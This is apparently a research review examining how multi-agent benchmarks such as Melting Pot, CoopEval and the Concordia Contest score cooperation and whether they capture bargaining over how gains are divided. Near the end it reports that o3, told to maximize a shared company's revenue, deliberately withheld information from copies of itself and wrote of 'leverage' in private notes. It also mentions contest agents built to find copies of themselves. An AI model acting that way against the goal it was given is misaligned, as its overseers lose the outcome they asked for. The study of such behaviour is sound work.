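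In their game Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while, which leaves the attacker alone with the apples. Leibo and colleagues trained peaceful policies where apples were plentiful and aggressive ones where they were scarce. They then paired the policies in every combination and averaged the rewards into four numbers: *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for defecting against a cooperator, and *S* for cooperating with a defector. A game is a sequential social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

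1. *R* > *P*, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. *R* > *S*, so mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
3. 2*R* > *T* + *S*, so mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. *T* > *R* (greed) or *P* > *S* (fear), so there is some reason to defect.

This definition leaves out a lot of conflict over division. It has only one *R*, so both players must gain equally from mutual cooperation. Bach or Stravinsky fails the first condition because, if "cooperate" means going to the other friend's favorite concert, two cooperators miss each other and get 0, as do two defectors. The third condition excludes games where the players do best by taking turns in unequal roles.

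### Schelling diagrams

A payoff table becomes unwieldy with more than two players, so *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a Schelling diagram. The horizontal axis shows how many of the other players cooperate. One line shows a player's average payoff for cooperating, and a second line shows the average payoff for defecting.

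In a social dilemma, players must earn more when everyone cooperates (the right end of the cooperators' line) than when nobody does (the left end of the defectors' line). Cooperating must also pay more when everyone else cooperates than when nobody else does. The defectors' line must be higher than the cooperators' line at some point. If it is higher on the left, players defect out of fear that others will, and if it is higher on the right, they defect out of greed. This version has no equivalent of the earlier version's third condition, so it includes games where the best plan is for only some players to cooperate at any one time.

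A Schelling diagram can hide a conflict over division because both its lines are averages. In the lopsided dilemma from earlier, mutual cooperation gives A 4 and B 2, and mutual defection gives each 1. A lone defector gets 5 if it is A and 3 if it is B, and a lone cooperator gets 0. Averaged over the two positions, the payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 4 for a lone defector, 0 for a lone cooperator and 1 for mutual defection. These are the payoffs of the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma that Leibo and colleagues use as their standard example. The two games therefore have the same Schelling diagram, although the rules of fair division disagree only about how to play the lopsided one.

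### SocialJax

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents nine sequential social dilemmas, most of them adapted from the larger Melting Pot suite. Its versions run on graphics processors and are much faster. A billion training steps on Coins take under three hours, compared with roughly 150 or 1,300 hours for the Melting Pot version, depending on the training software.

Coins is the original Coin Game, without the shared coins of Stastny and colleagues' bargaining version. Its players have little to negotiate, because each coin's color already shows who should take it.

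In Commons Harvest, often called Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. An empty spot has a 2.5% chance per step of growing an apple if at least three apples are nearby, a 0.1% chance if there is one, and no chance if there are none. The group does best if players leave some apples in every patch, but each player is tempted to take the last one before somebody else does.

In Clean Up, apples grow in an orchard only while a nearby river is fairly clean. Players earn a point for each apple they collect and nothing for cleaning the river. They can't do both at once because the river and the orchard are in different places.

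Guo and colleagues drew a Schelling diagram for each game, using agents trained on a shared reward as cooperators and agents trained on their own rewards as defectors. In the open version of Harvest, the diagram shows fear, and a single defector does severe damage by stripping patches bare. Clean Up shows greed, since a player gains by staying in the orchard once enough others are cleaning. Agents trained only on their own rewards never got Clean Up's apples growing and earned nothing. Agents trained to value another player's point half as much as their own reached a return of 1,780.

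The paper matches its games to four classic problems: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, the tragedy of the commons, and the Stag Hunt, in which hunters need each other's help to catch the most valuable prey. None of the nine games corresponds to Bach or Stravinsky.

### Who cleans the river?

Clean Up contains a conflict over division. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues trained groups of five agents with a penalty for earning more than the others. The groups succeeded when two agents did most of the cleaning while the other three mostly ate. There are ten ways to choose two cleaners out of five, and each agent would prefer one in which it eats.

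Suppose that in a simplified version with two players, if only one player cleans, it gets 1 apple and the other gets 5. If both clean, each gets 2, and if neither does, they get nothing. Each player does better by cleaning if the other doesn't (1 instead of 0) and by eating if the other does (5 instead of 2). This gives two efficient equilibria, and each player prefers the one in which the other cleans. Taking turns gives both an average of 3, which would satisfy any impartial rule, but the players still have to settle who goes first. If one player cleans faster, they may also disagree about whether it should do more of the cleaning.

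People take turns in this game. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), Hughes, Zhu and colleagues found that groups of five people kept the orchard productive when they could tell each other apart and track contributions, but failed when they were anonymous. This may be because anonymity makes it hard to know whose turn it is. Artificial agents with a built-in concern for reputation behaved similarly, although the researchers don't claim that reputation made people cooperate. An earlier version, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), reports that groups of agents that took turns more also earned more.

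The usual score for Clean Up is the total or average number of apples. Suppose two players do all the cleaning and get 20 apples each, while the other three get 120 each. The average is 80, the same as if all five had cleaned in turn and eaten 80. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues also report an equality score based on the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality:

equality = 1 − (the sum of |*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*| over all ordered pairs of players) ÷ (2 × number of players × total reward)

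In this example, equality is 1 − 1,200/4,000 = 0.7 with two permanent cleaners and 1 with equal turns. The score doesn't measure whether the players had trouble agreeing on an arrangement. A group that wasted half the game in a standoff before taking equal turns would also score 1. Its total would be lower, but a low total can also come from clumsy cleaning.

Besides the total, Guo and colleagues report how many river tiles were cleaned, but this count doesn't show who cleaned them. Agents trained on a fully shared reward cleaned about 110 tiles and reached a return of 970. Agents that counted others' points at half weight cleaned about 107 and reached 1,780. The amount of cleaning evidently doesn't fully explain how well a group does, and the way its members divide the work may be part of the difference.

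### How Melting Pot tests agents

Melting Pot provides better evidence on bargaining. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, and *Melting Pot 2.0* expanded it to more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios. Developers may train their agents in a game for as long as they like, and the benchmark then tests those agents alongside others they have never met.

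The tests also prevent developers from assigning roles in advance. Each agent is drawn independently from the developer's trained population, so a developer can't send two specialist cleaners and three specialist eaters to Clean Up. The agents have to decide their roles during the game, which requires some of the same abilities as bargaining.

However, the partners often set the division themselves. In one Clean Up scenario, four partners clean regardless of what anyone else does, so the visiting agents score best by only eating. In another, the partners clean for 200 steps and then eat for 200, and an efficient response is to clean while they eat.

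The main score is the average reward of the developer's agents, leaving out the partners, so an agent can score well by exploiting its partners. In Coins, for example, the best response to a partner that always cooperates is to take coins of both colors. The designers rescale the score so that, in most scenarios, 0 is the score of an agent that acts at random and 1 is the score of a selfish agent trained on that very scenario. *Beyond the high score* (2025) reports that a public contest based on the suite used a similar scale, with 1 for the best baseline method and 0 for the worst.

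The scale can also mislead. The random agent did so badly in Coins that every method *Melting Pot 2.0* tested seemed to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. *Melting Pot 2.0* also notes that in Harvest games where players can guard a room full of apples, taking turns would be more equal than keeping others out, but the score wouldn't reward turn-taking because the score is "insensitive to the distribution of rewards over players".

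### Bach or Stravinsky and Chicken

Several Melting Pot games turn a payoff table into a video game. Players collect tokens that stand for actions, and when one player zaps another, the mix of tokens each is carrying determines their payoffs. The game treats a player with five Bach tokens and one Stravinsky token as choosing Bach with probability 5/6. Players can watch what others collect, so they have some warning of a partner's choice.

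Bach or Stravinsky in this suite uses the symmetric payoffs described earlier. The two-player version has eight scenarios, two for each of four kinds of partner. The first kind always picks its own favorite, so the agent should give way. The second always picks the agent's favorite. The third copies the agent's last choice, which lets the agent keep its favorite, and the fourth alternates. No partner responds to appeals to fairness or gives way after repeated refusals, so the agent only has to recognize the partner's habit.

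Chicken comes closer to testing whether an agent will hold out for better terms. Two players who both choose "dove" get 3 each, a "hawk" facing a dove gets 5 while the dove gets 2, and two hawks get nothing. If the players take turns being the hawk, each averages 3.5, more than the 3 they would get by both always choosing dove. The game fails the third of the 2017 conditions, since 2 × 3 is less than 5 + 2.

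One of the Chicken partners plays hawk until the agent punishes it by playing hawk too. After that, it copies the agent's moves, so the two can take turns. An agent that always gives way gets 2 points per meeting. Compared with that, an agent that fights for three meetings loses 6 points, but it then gains 1.5 per meeting by taking turns and recovers the loss after four more meetings. This scenario rewards an agent for refusing a bad arrangement to get a fairer one, although the partner is programmed so that refusal will work.

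### Players with different tastes

Allelopathic Harvest contains a larger conflict of the same kind. Sixteen players share a field of 348 berry plants, which they can replant as red, green or blue. Eight players prefer red and eight prefer green. Each player gets 2 points for a berry of their preferred color and 1 for any other. Plants of a given color ripen faster the more of them there are, so a field with a single color produces the most.

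The ripening rule in *Melting Pot 2.0* is simple enough to calculate what each group can expect. With *b* plants of a color, each has a chance of 0.000005 × *b* of ripening at each step. Assume that players eat berries as soon as they ripen, that each group eats its own favorite color where both are available, and that the groups share other harvests equally. The expected points per 1,000 steps are then:

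| Field | Players who prefer red | Players who prefer green |
|---|---|---|
| **All red** | 606 | 303 |
| **All green** | 303 | 606 |
| **Half red, half green** | 303 | 303 |
| **A third of each color** | 168 | 168 |

Compromising on a field that is half red and half green is wasteful. Players who prefer green do no better than they would in an entirely red field, while players who prefer red lose half their points. Both groups would do better on average by tossing a coin to choose one colour for the whole field. Players are also tempted to free-ride, because planting takes time they could spend eating.

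The test scenarios mostly settle the conflict in advance. In one, four players who prefer red join twelve who plant green, and the newcomers have to accept green. In another, the twelve plant red, which suits the newcomers. In the third, fourteen of the developer's agents meet two outsiders who may plant the wrong color. No scenario has two equally large groups arrive with opposite conventions.

Other games in the suite also involve agreement on terms. In Fruit Market, apple farmers are better at growing apples but prefer to eat bananas, and the reverse is true of banana farmers. They can offer, say, two apples for one banana, and a trade happens only if another player makes the matching offer. In Territory, players earn points from walls painted in their own color. In one version, each player starts in a separate room, which suggests obvious borders. Another version has a random maze, so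 players have to work out new borders each time.

Daycare has the clearest difference between its two roles. A parent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs, while a child can reach only shrubs and likes only one kind of fruit. If the child goes 200 steps without eating, it has a tantrum, during which the parent earns nothing. The parent therefore has a reason to give some help, but the rules don't determine how much more it should give.

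### Comparing the games

The folk theorem implies that nearly any long game with patient players has several efficient equilibria. The third column below therefore has "yes" only where efficient play clearly leaves a choice open, such as who cleans or which berry to plant. The last column describes the partners in Melting Pot. SocialJax scores come from agents that trained together.

| Game | Incentive to defect | Several efficient equilibria | Conflicting preferences over them | Asymmetry between players | Unfamiliar partners |
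|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coins** | Yes | No | No | No | Cooperators, defectors, reciprocators |
| **Commons Harvest: Open** | Yes | No | No | No | Players who overharvest |
| **Clean Up** | Yes | Yes, who cleans | Yes | No | Cleaners, free-riders, turn-takers, reciprocators |
| **Chicken** | Yes, against a dove | Yes, who plays hawk | Yes | No | Hawks, doves, reciprocators |
| **Bach or Stravinsky** | No | Yes, which concert | Yes | No | Stubborn, copying and alternating players |
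| **Allelopathic Harvest** | Yes, leaving others to plant | Yes, which color | Yes | No | Planters of red or green |
| **Territory: Inside Out** | Yes, by invading | Yes, where borders run | Yes | Depends on the maze | Aggressive, tolerant and idle players |
| **Fruit Market** | No, trades are automatic | Yes, at what price | Yes | No | Farmers of the other fruit |
| **Daycare** | Yes, for the parent | Yes, how much help | Yes | Yes | Helpful and unhelpful parents, vocal and independent children |

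Conflict over division is fairly common in Melting Pot, but most of it is symmetric. *Melting Pot 2.0* calls its Bach or Stravinsky asymmetric because the players have different roles, yet each role is the mirror image of the other. The two groups of berry eaters also mirror each other. Taking turns or tossing a coin would satisfy any impartial rule in these games, so agents with different ideas of fairness would have little to disagree about. In the asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky in which Stastny and colleagues' agents failed, one concert has the larger total payoff and the other has equal payoffs. None of the games above was designed to pose that choice, though Daycare or an uneven maze could raise a similar one.

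### How often do researchers use these games?

There seems to be no systematic count, and a few examples can't replace one, but they suggest that researchers may not use a game even when the suite includes it. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) uses six Melting Pot games, including Chicken and Clean Up but not Bach or Stravinsky. An experiment in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) uses four, including the maze version of Territory. The researchers chose those four by how much earlier scores varied, which has no obvious connection to bargaining.

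*CoDreamer* (2024) includes Daycare, but gives both players the sum of their rewards and leaves out the unfamiliar partners. The parent and child then want the same thing, so the experiment tests coordination without any conflict over how much the parent should help.

Clean Up, by contrast, is very popular. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues cite a dozen studies that use it. SocialJax may strengthen the preference for dilemmas, because it offers faster versions of Clean Up, Harvest and Coins but not of Bach or Stravinsky, Allelopathic Harvest, Territory or Fruit Market. Teams with limited computing power have good reason to choose the faster environments.

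### The case for simple dilemmas

Simple dilemmas are useful because they isolate the temptation to free-ride. Even small complications can change what agents learn. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024), Yasir, Howes and colleagues trained pairs of agents in eight versions of a Stag Hunt with the same rewards. Two agents who reached the stag together earned 25 points each, while a plant was worth 2 and an agent who met the stag alone lost 1. In three of the four versions where the stag moved at random, the agents settled almost entirely for plants and rarely earned more than 4 of a possible 50 points between them. If the agents had also disagreed about how to share the stag, it would have been even harder to tell why they failed.

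Agents can also be tempted to free-ride after a successful negotiation. Two firms that have signed a contract still need agents that will keep to it when nobody is checking, and a social dilemma is a sensible test of that. Guo and colleagues' results support the claim that some training methods get the river cleaned where ordinary selfish training fails. Melting Pot can support the stronger claim that agents keep cleaning when strangers free-ride, because one of its scenarios adds three partners who never clean. Neither result is evidence that two developers' agents would agree on who should clean if they had learned different rules for dividing the work.

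## What do CoopEval and the Concordia Contest count as cooperation?

A language model can play a new game without special training because researchers can explain the rules in a prompt. They can also let it talk, vote and sign agreements, so tests for language models could examine bargaining more directly than Clean Up or Chicken does. CoopEval and the Concordia Contest are both meant to measure cooperation in mixed-motive situations. They score it differently, but neither score necessarily shows how the players divided the gains.

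### CoopEval's four dilemmas

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests six language models on four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before.

In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each seller gets that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price gets that price plus $2, and the other gets the lower price minus $2. If both charge $5, either can earn $6 by dropping to $4. Undercutting also earns more when both charge $4 or $3, so selfish sellers end up at $2.

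In the Trust Game, an investor has already put $1 into a manager's business and decides whether to add $4. The business quadruples the money. The manager, who can't see the investor's choice, decides whether to share the returns equally or keep them. If both cooperate, the investor by adding the $4 and the manager by sharing, they get $10 each. If the investor adds the $4 and the manager keeps everything, the investor gets nothing and the manager gets $20. If neither cooperates, they get $4 each.

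The Public Goods game gives three players 1 point each. Any points they contribute grow by half, and all three share the result equally. A contributor gets back only half a point for each point given, so everyone is tempted to let the others contribute.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning). They played in every possible combination and made more than 50,000 decisions. The prompt told each model to maximize its own points and labeled the actions "A0" and "A1" to avoid hinting at which was cooperative. Scores again run from 0 for universal defection to 1 for full cooperation.

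### Four ways to make cooperation pay

In a single round with nothing to support cooperation, every model but GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that can make it in a player's own interest to cooperate.

The first is repetition, where the models play the same partners again, see the last three rounds, and are told there is an 80% chance of another round. The second is reputation, where partners change every round but players can see each other's records. In one version, they can also see the records of a partner's earlier partners.

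The third is mediation, which lets players delegate their decision to a mediator whose plan is public. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then safe, because A never does worse by delegating than by defecting. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating too but only 1 by defecting, since the mediator would then defect for B. If B defects independently, A gets 1 either way, since the mediator would defect for A.

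The fourth is a contract that attaches payments to actions. If anyone who defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma must pay the other player 2 points, a lone defector gets 3 − 2 = 1 and its partner gets 0 + 2 = 2. Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

The table gives the average score in each game, calculated from the average payoffs, and the overall score:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Public Goods | Overall |
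|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| **Reputation, with earlier partners** | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Contracts did best overall, but repetition did better in the Trust Game. Reputation did surprisingly badly. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners with no record.

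The ranking changed in the Stag Hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues ran as a check. Its players have no reason to defect if they expect the others to cooperate. The two reputation systems did best, with average payoffs of 4.96 and 4.89 out of 5, and contracts did worst of the mechanisms, with 4.33. The contracts seem to have confused two of the weaker models. A mechanism that works well when players are tempted to defect may therefore be a poor choice for coordination problems.

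CoopEval also simulated what would happen if people kept switching to the models that earned more. Without a mechanism, the average fell to 0.02. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to at least 0.99, because models that often defected earned less and lost users.

### What the theorem leaves open

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each type of mechanism can support cooperation. If every player strictly prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, then the game with any one of the mechanisms added has an equilibrium that produces the preferred payoffs. For repetition and reputation, play must be likely enough to continue, and reputation also needs the fuller records. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means that no player would want to abandon their strategy at any point, even after another player had departed from theirs.

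The proof relies on the same kind of threat as the folk theorem, in this case a return to the original equilibrium. With contracts, the players propose, approve and sign one particular contract and refuse to cooperate under any other.

Players may not reach a good equilibrium even when one exists. Tewolde and colleagues note that universal defection is still an equilibrium under every mechanism. The theorem can also apply to several good outcomes at once. In symmetric Bach or Stravinsky, each friend gets 1.2 in the equilibrium where both choose at random. Both prefer (3,2) and (2,3) to this. The theorem therefore guarantees one equilibrium in which they always go to Bach and another in which they always go to Stravinsky, but it gives no way to choose between them.

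### How contracts bring back division

Payments between players can change how much each one gets. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. The overall score of 0.80 doesn't show this difference because it is an average across the models.

Claude's low average comes mostly from Public Goods, where it scored −0.31, worse than if everyone had defected. In the other games it scored at least 0.81. The Public Goods result is also very uncertain. A player in that game gains only half a point if everyone cooperates instead of defecting, but contract payments must be whole numbers, so paying one point lowers a player's score by 2. A few such payments could explain much of the result. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" when other models occasionally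 defect.

Gemini's result in CoopEval does not show that it negotiated a larger share. A contract in CoopEval sets one payment for each action and applies it to all players, so the payments cancel out when everyone takes the same action. In three of the games, the total payoff is largest only when all players cooperate, and they then get equal payoffs. A model can score above 1 in those games only when at least one player does not cooperate.

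The Trust Game is different, because (0,20) has the same total as (10,10). Suppose a contract makes anyone who takes the selfish action pay the other player $8. The manager gets 20 − 8 = 12 by keeping the returns and 10 by sharing them, so the manager keeps them. The investor gets 8 by investing and 4 by holding back, so the investor invests. Both prefer (8,12) to the (4,4) they would get without a contract.

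The investor would rather raise the payment to $11, because the manager would then share and each would get 10. The manager would rather lower it to $5, which gives the investor 5 and the manager 15. All three contracts leave both players better off than no contract, but the players disagree about which to sign, so they have a bargaining problem. CoopEval's average score can't distinguish between these contracts, because the payoffs always total 20 and the average is always 1. It is also 1 when the manager takes the investor's money and pays nothing.

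Tewolde and colleagues don't analyze the game this way, but their results are consistent with that reading. They checked how often each model's proposed contract would make mutual cooperation stable. In the Trust Game, 83% of Claude's proposals would, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models. In Public Goods, the figure for all models together was 94%. They take this to mean that contracts for the Trust Game are hard to design. That may be right, but this measure would also count a manager's deliberate proposal of an $8 payment as a failure.

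### Who chooses the terms?

Under mediation and contracts, each model first proposes a mediator or a contract. All the models then see the proposals and vote for every one they find acceptable. The proposal with the most votes wins, and a random draw breaks ties. A contract takes effect only if every player then signs it.

The vote removes much of the difficulty of choosing between equilibria, as intended. Tewolde and colleagues explain that similar proposals would have created a severe coordination problem if each player had picked separately from all of them. With the vote, one good proposal was often enough. In most combinations of game and mechanism, at least one proposal got everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time.

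The random draw could settle some bargaining problems. Suppose one friend proposes a mediator that sends both of them to Bach, the other proposes one that sends both to Stravinsky, and each votes only for their own. The draw then works like a fair coin. In the asymmetric version of the game, it would give them the expected payoffs of (3,1.5) that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules recommend. But that result would come from the design of the vote rather than from the agents. Two firms' agents that negotiate by email have no such procedure unless they first agree on one.

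Mediators in CoopEval must also take the same action for everyone who delegates, so they can't assign one player to clean a river while another picks apples. Many real agreements divide tasks in this way.

The models almost never mentioned inequality. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read the models' written reasoning and mark which of 15 kinds of justification appeared. Self-interest and equilibrium play were the most common in every mechanism, and the wish to avoid unequal payoffs was among the rarest. This is weak evidence that the models don't care about fairness, because the prompt told them to maximize their own points and full cooperation gave everyone the same payoff. Under mediation and contracts, GPT-5.2 also read only the reasoning behind the final move. Any argument about fair terms would more likely have come up earlier, when the models were writing proposals and voting on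 them.

Tewolde and colleagues intend CoopEval both as a test of "cooperation-oriented reasoning capabilities in mixed-motive games" and as a guide for people who design platforms for AI agents. The results support it well as a guide where the problem is temptation to defect, since the same models in the same games scored from 0.07 to 0.80 depending on the mechanism. In a later post, Tewolde cautions that other versions of the mechanisms might rank differently and says evaluations should examine who benefits from cooperation and who bears the burdens. The claim to test reasoning in mixed-motive games is too broad, because the games were chosen for their temptation to defect, and the score for the one game that also allows a dispute over shares doesn't depend on how the dispute ends.

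### The Concordia Contest

The Concordia Contest replaces payoff tables with stories in which characters talk freely. It ran at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, and Smith and colleagues reported the results in December 2025. A program called the game master describes the scene to each character and determines what happens when characters act. A language model then turns the outcome into scores.

The 25 competing teams wrote programs, rather than training their own models. Each program specified what the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, should remember and consider before acting. Using one model kept rich teams from winning with a better one, but it also makes the scores weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable.

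The contest has five settings, and most of them include some conflict over terms:

| Setting | What the characters do | What they may disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| **Reality Show** | Talk, then play the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or the Stag Hunt | Who gives way in Chicken |
| **Pub Coordination** | Choose a pub to visit with friends, knowing that some pubs may close | Whose favorite pub to visit |
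| **Haggling** | Bargain over the price of fruit in groups of two to four merchants | The price |
| **Labor Collective Action** | Decide each day whether to strike for higher wages or keep working | Who gives up wages to strike |
| **State Formation** | Negotiate an alliance between two villages that face raiders | What each village contributes |

Agents faced strangers in two kinds of test. In a resident test, most characters ran a team's agent, and a minority followed a strategy written by the organizers, such as stubbornness or naive altruism. This showed whether a cooperative group could survive contact with outsiders who behaved differently. In a visitor test, the team's agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the others' habits. The final evaluation used 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen, with new places, times and numbers of players.

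### Labels in theory, payoffs in practice

Any score for cooperation depends on a decision about which behavior is cooperative. Smith and colleagues propose that the designers of each setting make this decision in advance by dividing the possible strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones. An agent's score is then the share of players in the test who cooperate together. The researchers say this avoids the problems of comparing one person's welfare with another's.

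In some settings, however, the designers make that comparison when they choose the labels. According to the description of the strike, higher wages benefit everyone, but one of the characters is the boss who has to pay them. Calling the strike cooperative puts the workers' interests first, which may well be reasonable but is a judgment about whose welfare matters more.

The labels also can't be used to determine how players should divide a gain. Suppose a basket of apples is worth 1 coin to the seller and 5 coins to the buyer. Any price between 1 and 5 leaves both better off, so a designer would presumably label sales at 2 coins and 4 coins as cooperative, even though the seller gains 1 coin at the lower price and 3 at the higher one.

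The Concordia Contest scored agents by the returns they individually earned, not by the share of cooperators, according to the appendix of its report. The organizers argue that they built the settings so that agents had to cooperate skillfully to do well for themselves. That is plausible for a strike that fails unless enough workers join. But in the apple sale, a seller who holds out for 4 coins earns three times as much as one who accepts 2, even though both have made a deal. The returns therefore measure both whether an agent cooperates and how well it bargains.

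The average agent scored 0.43 on a scale from the lowest to the highest score theoretically possible in each scenario. Smith and colleagues say this leaves considerable room for progress. But one merchant may only be able to get the highest possible score if the other accepts a very bad price. In the apple example, if 0 meant no sale and 1 meant the best possible price, the seller's and buyer's scores would average 0.5 after any sale, however well they cooperated. An average of 0.43 would be quite good in that case, but poor in a game where everyone could score 1 together.

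Two transcripts from the haggling setting show how hard it is to judge cooperation from behavior alone. A merchant, Maeve, says she paid two coins each for some bruised apples, then offers them for one and a half and later for one and a quarter. She may have sold at a loss or lied about what she paid. The language model that summarized the transcripts praised her flexibility and "cooperative intent". It also credited another merchant, Ivy, with cooperative intent, though she held firm and failed to make a deal.

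### Which agents and skills did well?

The organizers ranked agents with Elo ratings, a system from chess that estimates strength from wins and losses. The five best agents then played in a final with a simple "rational agent" as a baseline. The agent that had ranked first against the organizers' characters came last in the final by Elo rating, below the baseline. The winner had previously ranked fourth. Its creator had designed it to look for common ground with the other characters while still taking into account its own expected profit. Some of these changes in rank may be noise, since other ranking methods also ordered the agents differently, but an agent's success clearly depended on its partners.

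Two teams tried to take advantage of the resident tests by building agents that looked for copies of themselves. They finished 20th and 23rd out of 26, counting the baseline.

Before the contest, the organizers listed the skills they expected each setting to require. Agents scored lower in settings that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior, with each requirement lowering the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Persuasion also most distinguished the best agents from the baseline, and the worst agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behavior.

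Smith and colleagues see this as evidence that the contest tests the skills they intended. The evidence is suggestive at best, because there are only five settings and some skills appear in just one. For example, coordination is listed only for the pub setting, so a low score there could equally be due to the unexpected closures, the private information or the scoring method.

The new scenarios and unfamiliar characters give some support to the organizers' claim to measure "general cooperative intelligence". Several teams reported much higher scores in development than in evaluation, which suggests their agents had adapted to particular scenarios. The claim is weakest where the players have to divide something, because a highly ranked agent may be good at finding deals or at getting the better side of them, and a single score doesn't distinguish the two. Some participants complained that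 the ratings didn't always match their own idea of cooperation.

### Helping when it costs nothing

Agents can fail to cooperate even when there is nothing to gain by defecting and nothing to divide. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this with ten copies of the same model working in an imaginary company. Each copy starts with different pieces of information and always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. Copies can request information from each other and send it for free, and the sender keeps what it sends. Each copy earns revenue only from the tasks it submits, but its instructions are to maximize the company's total revenue.

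The best plan is to ask for everything missing, answer every request and submit tasks as soon as they are ready. A program that did this completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The eight models tested completed between 6% and 79% of that number.

Yadav and colleagues then looked for the cause by automating one half of the exchange at a time. A model that still does badly when software makes all the requests is probably failing to answer them. If it still does badly when software answers all the requests, it is probably failing to ask for information or submit its work. The table shows results for six of the models, each as a share of the program's 204 tasks.

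| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| **o3-mini** | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| **o3** | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but had trouble doing its own part of the work. OpenAI's o3 could do the work almost perfectly when software answered its requests, but it often failed to answer requests from other copies of itself. Its private notes suggest that this was deliberate. In 39% of them, o3 planned to withhold information or wrote about leverage, and it called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes.

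The evidence about o3-mini is less convincing. Yadav and colleagues also attribute its failures to a lack of cooperation, but its output fell from 50% to 17% when software took over making requests. Unwillingness to share doesn't explain why o3-mini would do worse with less work to do. In the normal version, it answered most requests, and only 0.1% of its notes mentioned withholding. Perhaps the large number of automatic requests confused it.

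The remedies that worked also suggest different causes for different models. A bonus of $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece of information sent raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100. GPT-5-mini benefited more from being told the best plan in its prompt, which raised its output from 79 tasks to 157. The researchers found no relation between the models' general capability and their results, though eight models are too few to rule one out.

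This test comes closer than CoopEval to measuring willingness to help, because the prompt asks for the best group result and an agent loses nothing by helping. It doesn't test bargaining, since the copies have no reason to disagree about who should get what. o3 did badly partly because it treated the exchange as a negotiation. That habit is harmful among colleagues who share a goal, but it can be useful between firms. The workshop that makes bicycle frames would not want its agent to answer every question from the bicycle company, especially one about the lowest price the workshop would accept.

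## How do language models play when each prefers a different agreement?

The most direct way to find out whether a score from a social dilemma says anything about bargaining is to have the same models play both kinds of game. Several groups have done this with the Prisoner's Dilemma and Bach or Stravinsky, mostly without letting the models talk. They generally use a symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, often with 10 points for the player whose favorite the pair chooses, 7 for the other, and nothing if they miss each other. When the game lasts several rounds, the obvious solution is to take turns. The table shows what this and other patterns earn in ten rounds:

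| Pattern | A's points | B's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **They take turns** | 85 | 85 | 170 |
| **B always gives way** | 100 | 70 | 170 |
| **Both choose at random (average)** | 42.5 | 42.5 | 85 |
| **A always picks its favorite, B alternates** | 50 | 35 | 85 |
| **Both always pick their own favorite** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The players' total score is the same whether they take turns or one of them always gives way. It is also the same whether one player is stubborn or both are guessing. Some of the experiments below report only the total score or how often the players matched, which makes their results harder to interpret.

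### GPT-4 and a partner that took turns

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and several older models play many games with two players and two actions. Each game lasted ten rounds, and the prompt listed what both players had chosen and earned so far. The first version, from 2023, covered GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results are best read as a record of older models.

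The models did particularly well in games that reward self-interest, which for Akata and colleagues include the Prisoner's Dilemma and related games. They did worse in games that require coordination. But the scores measure points earned, so a good result in the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't mean that a model cooperated. If the other player defected once, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game, even when that player went back to cooperating.

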